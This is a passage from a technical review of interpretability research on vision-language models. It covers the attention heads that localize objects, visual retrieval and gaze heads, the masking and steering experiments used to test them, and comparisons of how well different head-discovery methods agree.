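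The gap may be smaller than it looks. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, also had LLaVA-1.5 write coordinates, and measured success rates of 35% for the smaller version and 47% for the larger. Their task was easier because each photo contained only one object of the requested type, but their scoring was stricter because they averaged the success rates at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The very low scores in the earlier test may therefore partly reflect how the researchers worded the request or read the answers.

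Schaumlöffel and colleagues also looked for the heads that help the model write a box. They took 50 photos and made a copy of each with the object painted out. They then ran the model on the copy, but replaced one head's output at the prompt positions with its output from the original photo. If the head carries information that the answer depends on, the correct coordinates should become more likely. They measured this with the mediation fraction:

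MF = (P_removed − P_replaced) / (P_removed − P_original)

P is the perplexity of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. Suppose P is 10 for the copy, 2 for the original photo and 6 for the copy with one head's output replaced. Then MF is 4/8, or 0.5, so replacing that head's output closes half of the gap.

Almost all heads had values near zero. The few with large values were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA-1.5 and in layers 16 to 22 in InternVL3.5-8B. L14 H24 and L14 H13 are within the range for LLaVA-1.5, but that doesn't mean they are among the heads with large values.

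In another experiment, Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the image tokens inside the object's outline, so that a dog's ear might end up below its paw. LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes were just as accurate as before. When they copied some of the object's tokens into the surrounding patches, the box grew to match. In LLaVA-1.5, the box seems to depend on which positions hold tokens from the object, and hardly on how its parts are arranged, which suggests that these heads may need to collect those positions. Arrangement matters more in InternVL3.5-8B, where shuffling cut the success rate from 73% to 38%.

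### A different set of heads for each phrase

Kang and colleagues use the same three heads for every description. Park and Han (2026), in *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, argue that different phrases in a caption often require different heads. They work with models that both interpret and generate images, and use the attention maps from interpreting a photo to train the generating part. For each phrase, such as "a checkered car", they select heads as follows:

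1. Set all weights below a map's average to zero.
2. Treat the 5% of patches that draw the most attention across all maps as sinks. Discard any map with less than 70% of its remaining weight outside the sinks, and set the sink patches to zero in the others.
3. Score each map by its total weight and its entropy, both relative to the other maps for that phrase. More weight and lower entropy give a higher score.
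4. Combine the eight best maps, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

Their entropy has the same form but covers individual patches, and each patch's probability is its share of the map's weight. A map with equal weight on nine adjoining patches has an entropy of ln 9, or 2.20, and a map with all its weight on one patch has an entropy of 0. Both maps score 0 in the cluster version. The patch version therefore favours small regions. A map with all its weight on one sink would have the best possible entropy, so it is important to remove the sinks first.

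Park and Han tested the method with BLIP-3o 4B on 1,000 images, using outlines from another segmentation system as the reference. With one set of heads for all phrases, 32% of the maps' weight fell inside the reference outline. Selecting heads for each phrase raised this to 37%, and also combining the eight highest-scoring maps raised it to 41%. The share of maps whose centre fell on the object rose from 60% to 72% over the same two steps. The reference outlines contain errors, so the differences are more informative than the absolute values.

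This seems to contradict the 20-point loss that Kang and colleagues found when they chose heads anew for each photo. Park and Han removed sinks from all the versions they compared, which may eliminate many compact clusters that are in the wrong place. They also combined eight maps, and got worse results with only the best one. A softer measure could also matter, because a map can have more of its weight on the object without giving an accurate box. No experiment has compared the two approaches on the same model and task.

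Another way to deal with sinks is to vary the question, because they hardly change when it does. *Beyond Static Cropping* compares attention with and without the question to find the part of the attention that depends on the question. *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) chooses whole layers in a related way, based on how a question changes where their heads attend. After a few constants had been set using labelled COCO photos, ten unlabelled questions were enough to apply the method to a new model.

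### Training the heads directly

If a few heads locate the evidence for an answer, training them to do it better might improve the answers. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind What Matters for Reasoning*, using outlines that SAM 3 drew automatically for phrases in captions and reference answers. They selected heads by how high their attention scores for image tokens were before the softmax and by how much of their image attention fell inside the outline. This selected 69 of 448 heads in Qwen3-VL-2B and 35 of 1,152 in Qwen3-VL-8B. High pre-softmax scores are a weak guide to image attention, because text tokens may have even higher scores.

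During fine-tuning, they combined the selected heads' scores into one map and added a loss of −ln m, where m is the share of that map's attention inside the outline. The loss is 1.61 when the share is 0.2 and 0.69 when it is 0.5. It doesn't depend on how the attention is distributed within the outline, so the heads can ignore patches that the outline includes by mistake. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. HallusionBench tests whether models give answers that fit misleading or unusual images.

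| Model and training | POPE | HallusionBench | MMVP | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B, original | 89.0 | 44.1 | 51.3 | 67.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 35.3 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| With the attention loss | 89.9 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 88.0 | 58.5 | 65.3 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 86.5 | 56.6 | 64.0 | 71.2 |
| With the attention loss | 88.5 | 59.5 | 69.3 | 75.4 |

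Ordinary fine-tuning on this data made the models worse on almost every benchmark, and much of the attention loss's advantage over it comes from avoiding that damage. Most gains over the original models are below two points. The choice of heads mattered in Qwen3-VL-2B, where applying the loss to random heads from the same late layers gave an average score 3.9 points lower than applying it to the selected heads, and applying it to all heads was worse still. In one case, the trained model missed a blurred pet bed in the background, which suggests that concentrating attention can make faint evidence easier to miss.

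Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, trained even fewer heads in Qwen3.5-4B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They ranked its heads by how strongly they attended to the relevant box in a separate set of questions, then trained the top ten. For each fact in the model's reasoning, such as "the kite is blue", they compared a head's attention on the kite's box with its attention on an equally large area of background:

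preference = attention on box / (attention on box + attention on background)

A head that gives the box an attention of 0.03 and the background 0.01 has a preference of 0.75. A preference of 0.5 means equal attention to both. The ten heads averaged about 0.75 when the model stated a fact but only 0.50 when it gave the final answer, which follows from facts it has already written. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the loss, −ln(preference), only where the reasoning states a fact. The loss doesn't depend on the total attention to the image, and they found that increasing this total alone did not help.

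Training consisted of fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, then reinforcement learning. Accuracy on three benchmarks about small details in large photos rose from 74.1% to 76.6%, and the model wrote 24% fewer tokens. Keeping the attention loss during reinforcement learning accounted for 0.9 points of the accuracy gain. In that stage, the heads' preference for the right region rose from 0.76 to 0.86 on a fixed set of reasoning texts, so clearly better attention brought only a small gain in accuracy.

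The fine-tuning stage gives better evidence on whether the model uses these heads, because the attention loss could directly change only the ten heads' query matrices during that stage. Models with and without the loss were trained on the same data in the same order, and the loss raised accuracy from 74.7% to 76.1%. The difference is small and comes from one training run per version, but unlike a match between an attention map and an outline, it is some evidence that the answers depend on where these heads attend.

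## Heads the answer depends on: visual retrieval heads and gaze heads

Masking and steering can show whether a model uses the heads that attend to the right object. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, published by KAIST researchers in August 2026, reports masking tests on eleven models. The researchers named the heads they found visual retrieval heads, after the retrieval heads in text-only models, which copy a needed fact from a long document into the answer.

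The models had to write the coordinates of a box around the object that a RefCOCO description refers to. This task is suitable because the annotated box marks exactly which image tokens the model has to read.

### Scoring heads by their attention to the target

Earlier searches for specialized heads ranked them by different attention scores. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* puts most of these scores into one formula:

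score = Ωₛ [ (1/|Q|) Σₜ Φⱼ a(t, j) ]

Here a(t, j) is the weight that a head gives to image token j from text position t. The formula leaves three choices open:

- **Query positions (Q).** The text positions t can be the words of the prompt or the tokens of the answer as the model writes it.
- **Combination over the region (Φ).** The score can add up the weights on all tokens inside the box. Alternatively, it can be 1 if the head's most-attended token lies in the box and 0 if not.
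- **Combination over samples (Ω).** The final score can be the average over all samples s, or the share of samples in which the head ranks among the best. Localization heads come from a count of this second kind.

Suppose a head puts weights of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07 on three tokens inside the box and 0.12 on a sink outside it. The weights inside the box sum to 0.25, but the most-attended token is the sink, so the all-or-nothing version gives 0.

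To compare the options, the researchers ranked heads on 200 RefCOCO samples, masked the top 20 and tested the models on 8,611 other samples. The table shows the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. A lower figure means the heads selected using that score were more important.

| How heads are scored | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads masked | 86.1 | 91.3 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
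| Answer tokens, sum, average | 7.5 | 20.4 | 8.8 | 32.0 |
| Prompt tokens instead of answer tokens | 7.7 | 51.1 | 15.8 | 45.7 |
| Most-attended token instead of sum | 8.1 | 33.6 | 7.9 | 64.0 |
| Selection count instead of average | 8.0 | 22.0 | 9.9 | 37.6 |

Selecting heads by their attention from answer tokens found more important heads than using prompt tokens in all four models, though the difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B is tiny. The researchers' explanation is that the attention that determines the answer occurs while the model is generating it. During prompt processing, a head's attention to the object may have little to do with the coordinates. They also conclude that the other two choices matter little, but in InternVL3.5-8B, switching from the sum to the most-attended token weakened the result more than switching to prompt tokens did.

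The advantage of answer tokens also depends on how many heads are masked. With five heads, the best score varies by model. With 50, prompt tokens did better in Qwen3-VL-8B (7.2 against 9.3) and InternVL3.5-8B (10.4 against 17.0). The most important heads seem to be near the top of the ranking based on answer tokens, while the ranking based on prompt tokens includes enough of them further down.

The best query positions may depend on the task as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, had models search long documents for one relevant passage or picture, and scored heads by the attention from the question's tokens. They subtracted the attention that the same document tokens received when the question was just "N/A", which should remove most attention to sinks. Masking the selected heads only while the model wrote its answer hurt performance much less than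 masking them while it read the document and question too, so part of the retrieval in this task happens before the first answer token.

### Masking the top 20 heads

In the four models above, 20 heads make up 1.7% to 2.6% of the total. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* repeats the test on seven more models, with 500 RefCOCO samples each. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes.

| Model | Language model | No masking | 20 random heads masked | Top 20 masked |
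|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.0 |
| Magma-8B | Llama-3 | 68.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | Llama-3 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 5.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | Gemma 2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | DeepSeekMoE | 93.0 | 91.6 | 21.4 |
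| InternVL2.5-8B | InternLM2.5 | 90.0 | 86.8 | 11.4 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | GLM | 86.4 | 85.8 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision | Phi | 74.2 | 73.8 | 18.0 |

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was still 79% with the top five heads masked, but fell to 10% with the top ten masked. Other heads can evidently make up for the loss of a few.

Masking the same number of localization heads did far less harm in the four models where the researchers compared the two kinds of head. A head can therefore mark an object clearly for a human observer even if the model can output the bounding box almost as well without it.

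The random heads are a weaker comparison because they were not drawn from the same layers as the visual retrieval heads, which lie in the middle of the network (layers 14 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B). This difference mattered in the document task of Li and colleagues, where Qwen3-VL-8B found the right picture in 55.0% of cases with no heads masked. Accuracy fell to 35.7% when they masked 58 random heads, to 22.8% with 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones, and to zero with the selected heads. More than half of the drop in accuracy could therefore come from masking any 58 heads in those layers. That task is harder than drawing a box and more heads were masked, so the share may differ on RefCOCO.

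*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* sets a head's entire output to zero, which also blocks information from text, so a drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the answer depended on what the head read from the image. Li and colleagues dealt with this by cutting only the selected heads' connections from the relevant passage or picture to the question and the answer. Accuracy still fell from 55% to zero for pictures and from 100% to 21% for text passages. At least in that task, the model depends on these heads for the evidence they read.

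### Errors after masking

After the top 20 heads were removed, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still wrote correctly formatted boxes but put them in the wrong place. General damage would probably have garbled the text, so the removal seems to have specifically impaired the model's ability to locate the object.

The same heads matter for tasks that don't involve boxes. The researchers took the 20 heads they had found on RefCOCO and masked them on seven question-answering benchmarks. These are the accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B:

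| Benchmark | What it tests | No masking | Random heads masked | Visual retrieval heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial457 | Attributes of single objects | 78.2 | 76.4 | 36.9 |
| VAW | Attributes such as colour | 74.8 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| SpatialRGPT | Size of objects | 50.8 | 46.2 | 22.9 |
| CV-Bench | Spatial reasoning | 87.6 | 87.1 | 68.7 |
| MMStar | Questions that need the image | 63.0 | 63.3 | 47.7 |
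| CountBenchQA | Counting | 88.4 | 89.6 | 74.5 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 66.5 | 69.4 | 43.0 |

Accuracy also fell on every benchmark in the other three models, by 9 to 36 points. These losses are smaller than those on RefCOCO, partly because a model can guess the answer to a multiple-choice question but not the coordinates of a box, and partly because some questions don't require picking out one object. Counting accuracy fell least in Qwen3-VL-8B, perhaps because the relevant objects often fill much of the photo.

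In the published examples, the masked model tends to overlook things in the image. Asked about the colour of a purple bike, it replied that the bike was not clearly visible, and it denied that a purple jet was in the picture. Losing these heads clearly makes answers less faithful to the image, but these examples are not evidence that it causes the opposite error, object hallucination, in which a model names objects that aren't there.

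### The same heads in models with the same language model

Several of the eleven models share a language model but have different vision encoders, projectors and training data. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, which both build on Qwen2.5, share 15 of their top 20 heads. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which build on Qwen3, share 18. Two random sets of 20 heads would share less than one on average.

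The shared positions also matter to both models. The researchers found the top 20 heads in one model and masked the heads with the same layer and head numbers in the other. Masking Magma's top 20 positions in LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B cut accuracy from 85.8% to 5.8%, about as far as masking that model's own top 20. Masking LLaVA-NeXT's top 20 positions in Magma cut accuracy from 68.8% to zero, whereas masking Magma's own top 20 left it at 7.8%. Attention to the target is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which heads matter.

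The language model probably already had heads for finding information before it received any images, and training on images repurposed them. Li and colleagues found support for this when they compared Qwen3-VL-8B with the text-only Qwen3-8B. Of the 58 heads that attended most to the relevant text, 46 were the same in both models, compared with about three expected by chance. That comparison covers only text, but across six vision-language models, about half of the top heads for finding text were also top heads for finding pictures. The overlap was 79% between the top heads for ordinary text and those for text inside a picture.

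Kim and colleagues also found that the heads that mattered for naming objects were distributed similarly across the layers of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which share a language model.

### Gaze heads

In *Gaze Heads*, Gandikota and Bau (June 2026) asked whether any heads attend to each part of an image as the model describes it, much as people look at things while mentioning them. They used comic strips with six panels side by side because it is clear where a model should attend when it describes a given panel.

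For each of 500 strips, they asked Qwen3-VL-8B what was happening in the first panel, then in the second, and so on. Each time they read every head's attention at the last prompt token. The gaze score is the average weight on the panel in question:

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

where A(k, j) is the total weight on panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over the strips. Here is an invented head on a strip with only three panels:

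| Question about | Weight on panel 1 | Weight on panel 2 | Weight on panel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Panel 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Panel 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The score is the average of the diagonal, (0.30 + 0.40 + 0.35)/3 = 0.35. A head that moves perfectly from panel to panel but puts only 0.03 of its attention on the image would score 0.03. Gandikota and Bau intended this, since such a head reads little from the image. But a head that puts 0.60 of its attention on panel 2 for every question would score 0.20 without following the question. With six panels, such a head can score at most 1/6, or about 0.17. Most of the model's 1,152 heads score below 0.05, and a few score above 0.5, so the highest-ranked heads certainly follow the question. Gandikota and Bau call the top 100 gaze heads, and most of these lie in layers 20 to 28.

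A different experiment pointed to the same layers. The experiment measured the average difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the instruction to read the comic in reverse, then added that difference to the vectors of one layer at a time. This made the model count panels from the right, but only when the change was in layers 20 to 28. The same technique worked poorly for the other 719 possible panel orders, so a single direction in the vectors cannot explain how the model finds an arbitrary panel.

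The gaze heads also attend to the panel being described when no question specifies a panel. While the model described a whole strip, their attention stayed on panel 1 until the description of that panel ended, moved to panel 2 within a few tokens, and continued through to panel 6. When the model had to tell the story backwards, their attention moved from right to left. A hundred random heads showed no such pattern.

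### Steering the answer

To test whether the model's answer depends on where the gaze heads attend, Gandikota and Bau forced all 100 of them to attend to one panel. Before the softmax, they added a very large number to the attention scores of that panel's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other panels. They didn't change the scores of text tokens, but because the softmax uses exponentials, those tokens also end up with practically no weight. The other heads work as before.

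The model then had to name the main event of the strip, a question it normally answers with a summary of all six panels. Claude Sonnet, another AI model, decided which panel each answer matched best. Over 500 new strips with each panel as the target in turn, the answer matched the target 83.1% of the time, where chance is 16.7%. The table compares gaze heads with other ways of choosing heads for the same intervention:

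| Number of heads steered | Gaze heads | Heads with unusually high image attention for their layer | Localization heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3 | 10.0 | 24.3 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 63.2 | 36.2 | 41.7 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 83.1 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 14.6 |
| 200 | 73.0 | 58.2 | 58.8 | 13.5 |

Steering more than 100 heads makes the result worse, and steering all 1,152 lowers it to 0.9% because the output turns into gibberish. This would be expected if every head attends only to the chosen panel, since the model then has no access to the question or to the answer it has generated so far.

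Steering 100 localization heads or 100 heads with high image attention controls the answer fairly well. The gaze score's advantage is greatest when only a few heads are steered, so attention that follows the question seems to be a better sign of a head's influence than strong or compact attention. All three selections used comic strips, which suits the gaze score particularly well.

The exact figures depend on details of the test. With other wordings of the question, accuracy for gaze heads was between 65% and 80%. The random heads in the table come from layers 20 to 35, but random heads from the lower-scoring half of the model steered 38.6% of the answers. Neither this study nor *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* compares its heads with more than one random draw, a weakness that Kadir and Sonntag (2026) criticize in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*

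Gandikota and Bau also changed the target while the model was writing, redirecting the gaze heads to a new panel every 50 tokens in an order unrelated to the story. The order of the panels in the model's description had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets. When the judge did not know the targets, the correlation was 0.59, and 71% of the 50-token segments matched their target, against 16% with random heads. The model kept numbering its descriptions 1, 2, 3 while their content followed the gaze heads, so numbering and visual content seem to depend on different parts of the model.

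The heads found on comics also worked on ordinary photos. Gandikota and Bau steered them to an object's bounding box in a COCO photo and asked the model to name the main object in that part of the image. It named the right type of object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they steered random heads. For small objects, which cover only a few image tokens, the figures were 61.7% and 18.6%.

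This is strong evidence that gaze heads can control what the model describes. It doesn't show that they are necessary, because Gandikota and Bau did not mask them, and other heads might perform the same function if they were masked.

### Model families that resist steering

Gandikota and Bau repeated the search and the steering test on nine more models. For each model, the table gives the number of heads that worked best and the percentage of answers that matched the target. They chose the number of heads using the same strips they tested on, so the percentages are somewhat too high.

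| Model | Heads steered | Gaze heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 10 | 68.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 75 | 72.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100 | 83.1 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 500 | 70.2 | 12.0 |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 100 | 68.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 140 | 62.7 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 160 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 100 | 35.3 | 26.7 |
| Bunny-3B | 10 | 8.3 | 0.0 |

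Steering works well in the Qwen, Ovis and InternVL models, poorly in the two LLaVA models, and not at all in Bunny. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this difference comes from the vision encoder, which they say was trained together with the language model in the models that respond well but kept frozen in LLaVA and Bunny. A frozen encoder may produce image tokens that are too similar across panels for a few heads to select the right ones.

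The best evidence for this is that Ovis and Bunny both use a SigLIP encoder, which was trained further for Ovis but not for Bunny. But the two also differ in many other ways, including their language models, so Gandikota and Bau present the explanation as a hypothesis. The format of the strips is a less likely cause. They were squeezed into a square for LLaVA, which made each panel very narrow, but the same was done for Ovis and InternVL.

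LLaVA models have heads that locate objects, even though steering works poorly in these models. Three localization heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B mark described objects well, and LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B could hardly write a correct bounding box without its top 20 visual retrieval heads. Steering tests the effect of forcing a head to attend to a panel, not whether the head finds an object or whether the model needs that head.

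### Why many heads contribute when a few can suffice

The experiment by Kim and colleagues on naming the main object in a photo gives a less tidy picture, in which many heads contribute a little. Their method, called head attribution, is the regression on groups of blocked heads that had revealed no link between a head's importance and its attention weight. For every photo, they blocked a random 75% of the heads from reading the image and repeated this 10,000 times with different groups. They rescaled the score of the correct word so that it was 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked, then fitted a linear model:

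predicted score = b + Σₙ θₙxₙ

Here xₙ is 1 if head n can read the image and 0 if it cannot, and θₙ is the head's estimated contribution. On groups of heads not used for the fit, this simple model explained 77% to 92% of the variation in the score, depending on the vision-language model.

Head attribution finds heads that ordinary masking misses. Suppose either of two heads can supply the word "dog" on its own. Masking only one changes nothing because the other still supplies the word, so both appear useless. Head attribution blocks each head 75% of the time. Unblocking one makes a difference whenever the other is blocked, so each gets a contribution of about 0.75.

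Kim and colleagues then used the estimates to find how many heads suffice and how many they had to block to stop the model. For the first number, they started with every head blocked and opened the heads with the highest contributions until the score reached 0.8. For the second, they started with the intact model and blocked heads in the same order until the score fell below 0.2. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. In the example, opening one head is enough to produce "dog", but preventing it requires blocking both.

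Some heads contributed in nearly every photo, and others only for certain kinds of object. For a given type of object, similar heads contributed even when its size and position varied, and also when it appeared in sketches or clip art. The heads hardly changed across ten wordings of the question. One head can pass on the identity of different objects. When Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to L20 H5 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, its output decoded to "dog" for a photo of a dog, and to "bread" and "cookies" for a photo of a doughnut.

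These results about small sets of heads conflict less with the other studies than they appear to. A researcher can read an object's position from three localization heads, whether or not the model uses those heads. A hundred gaze heads are enough to redirect an answer, but the remaining thousand may also contribute. Both results are compatible with the finding that many heads help to name an object.

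Visual retrieval heads are harder to reconcile with it, because removing only 20 was enough to make the models fail. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. A model has to pick out one object among similar ones and locate its edges to write a box, but it needs only the category to name the main object, and it can get that from many image tokens, including some in the background. The measures also differ, since a box counts as wrong as soon as its IoU drops below 0.5, whereas the score of the correct word can fall a long way before the model chooses another word. Kim and colleagues also blocked only what a head reads from the image and replaced it with average values, which is a smaller change than deleting the head's whole output. Applying head attribution to the box task would show how much each difference matters.

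## Whether different searches find the same heads

Researchers have named several kinds of head that attend to the right part of an image, but different names may refer to some of the same heads. Gandikota and Bau compared gaze heads, localization heads and image heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, using the same 500 comic strips to find each set. Image heads give the image unusually high attention for their layer.

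| Sets compared | Shared among the top 10 | Shared among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze and image heads | 0 | 43 |
| Gaze and localization heads | 1 | 26 |
| Image and localization heads | 0 | 33 |
| All three | 0 | 13 |

The model has 1,152 heads, so two random sets of 100 would share about nine and three random sets would share about one. The searches' sets of 100 therefore overlap much more than chance would predict, but their top tens share almost no heads. The counts can't explain this pattern, because the three searches score heads by different criteria: attention that follows the question, attention in a compact cluster, and total attention relative to other heads in the layer.

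### Twelve searches on one model

In October 2026, Kadir and Sonntag isolated some of these choices by varying them one at a time. They ran 12 searches on Qwen3-VL-8B, one for every combination of the following:

- The question identifies a panel by its position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or by a description ("Find the truck.").
- The query position is the last prompt token, the words of the question or the tokens of the answer.
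- The images are strips of six comic panels or strips of six COCO photos.

Each search ranks heads by their average attention to the panel in question and keeps the top 100. The gaze-head search uses position questions about comic strips and measures attention from the last token. The searches modeled on the one for visual retrieval heads use description questions and measure attention from the question's words or the answer tokens. The table shows how many of the 100 heads stay the same when one choice changes.

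| What changes | Median shared | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sample of strips | – | 96–99 |
| Image collection | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question type | 55 | 35–79 |
| Query position | 49 | 36–79 |

The last two medians each combine a group of low overlaps with a group of high ones. The two question types lead to sets that share only 35 to 37 heads when attention is read at the last token, but 73 to 79 when it is read at the question's words, so no pair is close to the median of 55. Similarly, sets found from the question's words and from the answer tokens share 70 to 79 heads, while either shares only 36 to 51 with sets found from the last token. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from searches that read attention at the last token.

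The images also have little effect on which heads are found in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. Of the top 20 heads found in Qwen3-VL-8B with RefCOCO, 18 are also in the top 20 for Toloka, a crowdsourced set of visual questions, and 17 are in the top 20 for RefSpatialBench, which emphasizes spatial relations.

The original gaze search and the retrieval search at the question's words share only two of their top 20 heads in this model. Kadir and Sonntag then kept the gaze question but read attention at its words, using COCO strips. The new top 20 shared 7 heads with the original gaze set, 10 with one retrieval set and 14 with the other. Much of the difference between gaze heads and retrieval heads therefore comes from where the researcher reads the attention.

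In seven other models, the gaze and retrieval sets shared between 25 and 86 of their top 100 heads. The highest overlaps may mean little, because in one model a random set shared 76 heads with the gaze set. Chance would produce that overlap if the model had only about 130 heads to choose from.

### Measuring steerability and necessity

Two different sets of heads could still have the same function, so Kadir and Sonntag ran the same two tests on all 12 sets. Steerability measures whether forcing the heads to attend to one part of an image shifts the answer towards that part. Necessity measures whether the model does worse when the heads cannot attend to the image.

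For steerability, the model sees a two-by-two grid of photos and a question with four options, one for each cell. The heads in set S are steered to a cell at the strength used for gaze heads, while all other heads work normally. The model doesn't write an answer. The test uses the probabilities of the four option letters, rescaled to add up to 1:

steerability(S) = average of [P(c | S → cell of c) − P(c | S → cell of d)]

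Here c is the correct option and d is a randomly chosen wrong one. In a made-up example, c is "dog" and d is "boat". If P(dog) is 0.70 with the heads steered to the dog and 0.45 with them steered to the boat, the item scores 0.25. The model's existing preference for "dog" affects both terms and cancels. A negative score means "dog" is less likely when the heads are steered to the dog than when they are steered to the boat.

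For necessity, the model answers a four-option question about what a photo from ImageNet shows. The researchers block the set's attention to all image tokens, once with a photo that shows the correct answer and once with an unrelated photo:

necessity(S) = (fall in P(c) with the matching photo) − (fall in P(c) with the unrelated photo)

One example is the set of heads found from description questions, the question's words and COCO strips. In a repeat run with 400 items, blocking this set lowered the average P(c) from 0.995 to 0.883 on matching photos and raised it from 0.217 to 0.230 on unrelated ones. The score is the drop on matching photos minus the drop on unrelated ones, or 0.112 − (−0.013) = 0.125.

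The unrelated photo controls poorly for general damage to the model, because the model is already guessing on those items and damage can't lower the probability much further. In practice, the score is the drop in probability on matching photos plus some noise, so other controls have to rule out general damage.

### Heads found from the question's words

The table gives the main results for each set of 100 heads. The random column gives the average of 20 layer-matched random sets for each set from COCO photos.

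| Question | Attention read at | Necessity, comics | Necessity, photos | Steerability, photos | Steerability, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Last token | −0.009 | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Position | Question's words | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Position | Answer tokens | 0.017 | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Description | Last token | 0.002 | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
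| Description | Question's words | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Description | Answer tokens | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

The model depends on the heads found from the question's words, most clearly those found with description questions. Kadir and Sonntag compared two sets of these heads with 250 layer-matched random sets each. The random sets scored about zero on average, and both sets of heads scored higher than all of their random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations of the random scores. None of the four sets found from the last token scored higher than its random sets.

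Only the two strongest results remain significant after correction for testing 12 sets. Failing the correction is weak evidence against the others, because a comparison with 20 random sets can't produce a p-value below 1/21 (about 0.048), which is too high to pass even if the discovered set beats all 20.

Blocking heads that attend strongly to the image is not enough to produce the effect. Blocking the 100 heads with the most image attention gave a score of −0.002. Other sets, including attention-sink heads, entire layers and 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025. These sets are weaker controls because many of their heads attend little to the image, so blocking that attention removes little.

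A further test hid only one cell of a photo grid from the heads. It compared P(c) when a wrong cell was hidden with P(c) when the correct cell was hidden, so general damage should affect both equally. The largest possible difference was 0.716. Sets of heads found from the question's words or the answer tokens gave differences of 0.18 to 0.38, while those found from the last token gave at most 0.007.

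The effect of blocking also depends on the token position. With the strongest photo set, blocking the heads only at the question and option words gave a score of 0.140, while blocking them only at the last prompt token gave zero. This is consistent with the route through the text positions, which Qwen3-VL-4B relied on more when a question listed possible answers.

A necessity score of zero doesn't prove that the model never uses a head. Experiments by Salazar and colleagues showed that the text positions can hold a second copy of what the last token reads from the image.

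The strongest result also appeared in Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029), though it was much smaller. The result for position questions read at the question's words did not appear in either model. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a set of heads found from the last token was weakly needed (0.024).

Kadir and Sonntag also searched five more models and tested them on eight other benchmarks, comparing each discovered set with one random set. Sets found from the question's words or the answer tokens scored 0.07 to 0.40 on necessity, always higher than their random set. The gaze-type set scored at most 0.024 in four of the models, but 0.223 in Qwen3.5-9B, about as high as the other sets. If Qwen3.5-9B is the model with only about 130 heads to choose from, the similar score is unsurprising, because any two sets of 100 would be largely the same.

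### Why random heads can steer an answer

None of the 12 discovered sets steered clearly better than random heads from the same layers. In every comparison, at least two of the 20 random sets scored as high as the discovered set. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84, while the best discovered set reached 0.173. The amount of attention random heads normally give the image did not predict how well they steered.

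The steering strength, which is the number added to or subtracted from the attention scores, probably explains much of this. At the usual strength of 10,000, a steered head puts practically all its weight on the chosen cell, whatever it would normally attend to. The searches select heads by where they attend, which steering this strong overrides.

A pilot with weaker steering gave different results. At a strength of 3, the set found from description questions scored 0.87 and the set found from the question's words scored 0.79, while their random sets averaged −0.10 and 0.20. The gaze-type set from comics scored 0.31, against an average of −0.13 for its random sets. Each of these three sets scored higher than all of its random sets, but the gaze-type set from photos scored only 0.03, against an average of 0.07. The pilot used only 200 items, and with five random sets per discovered set, the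 lowest possible p-value was 1/6.

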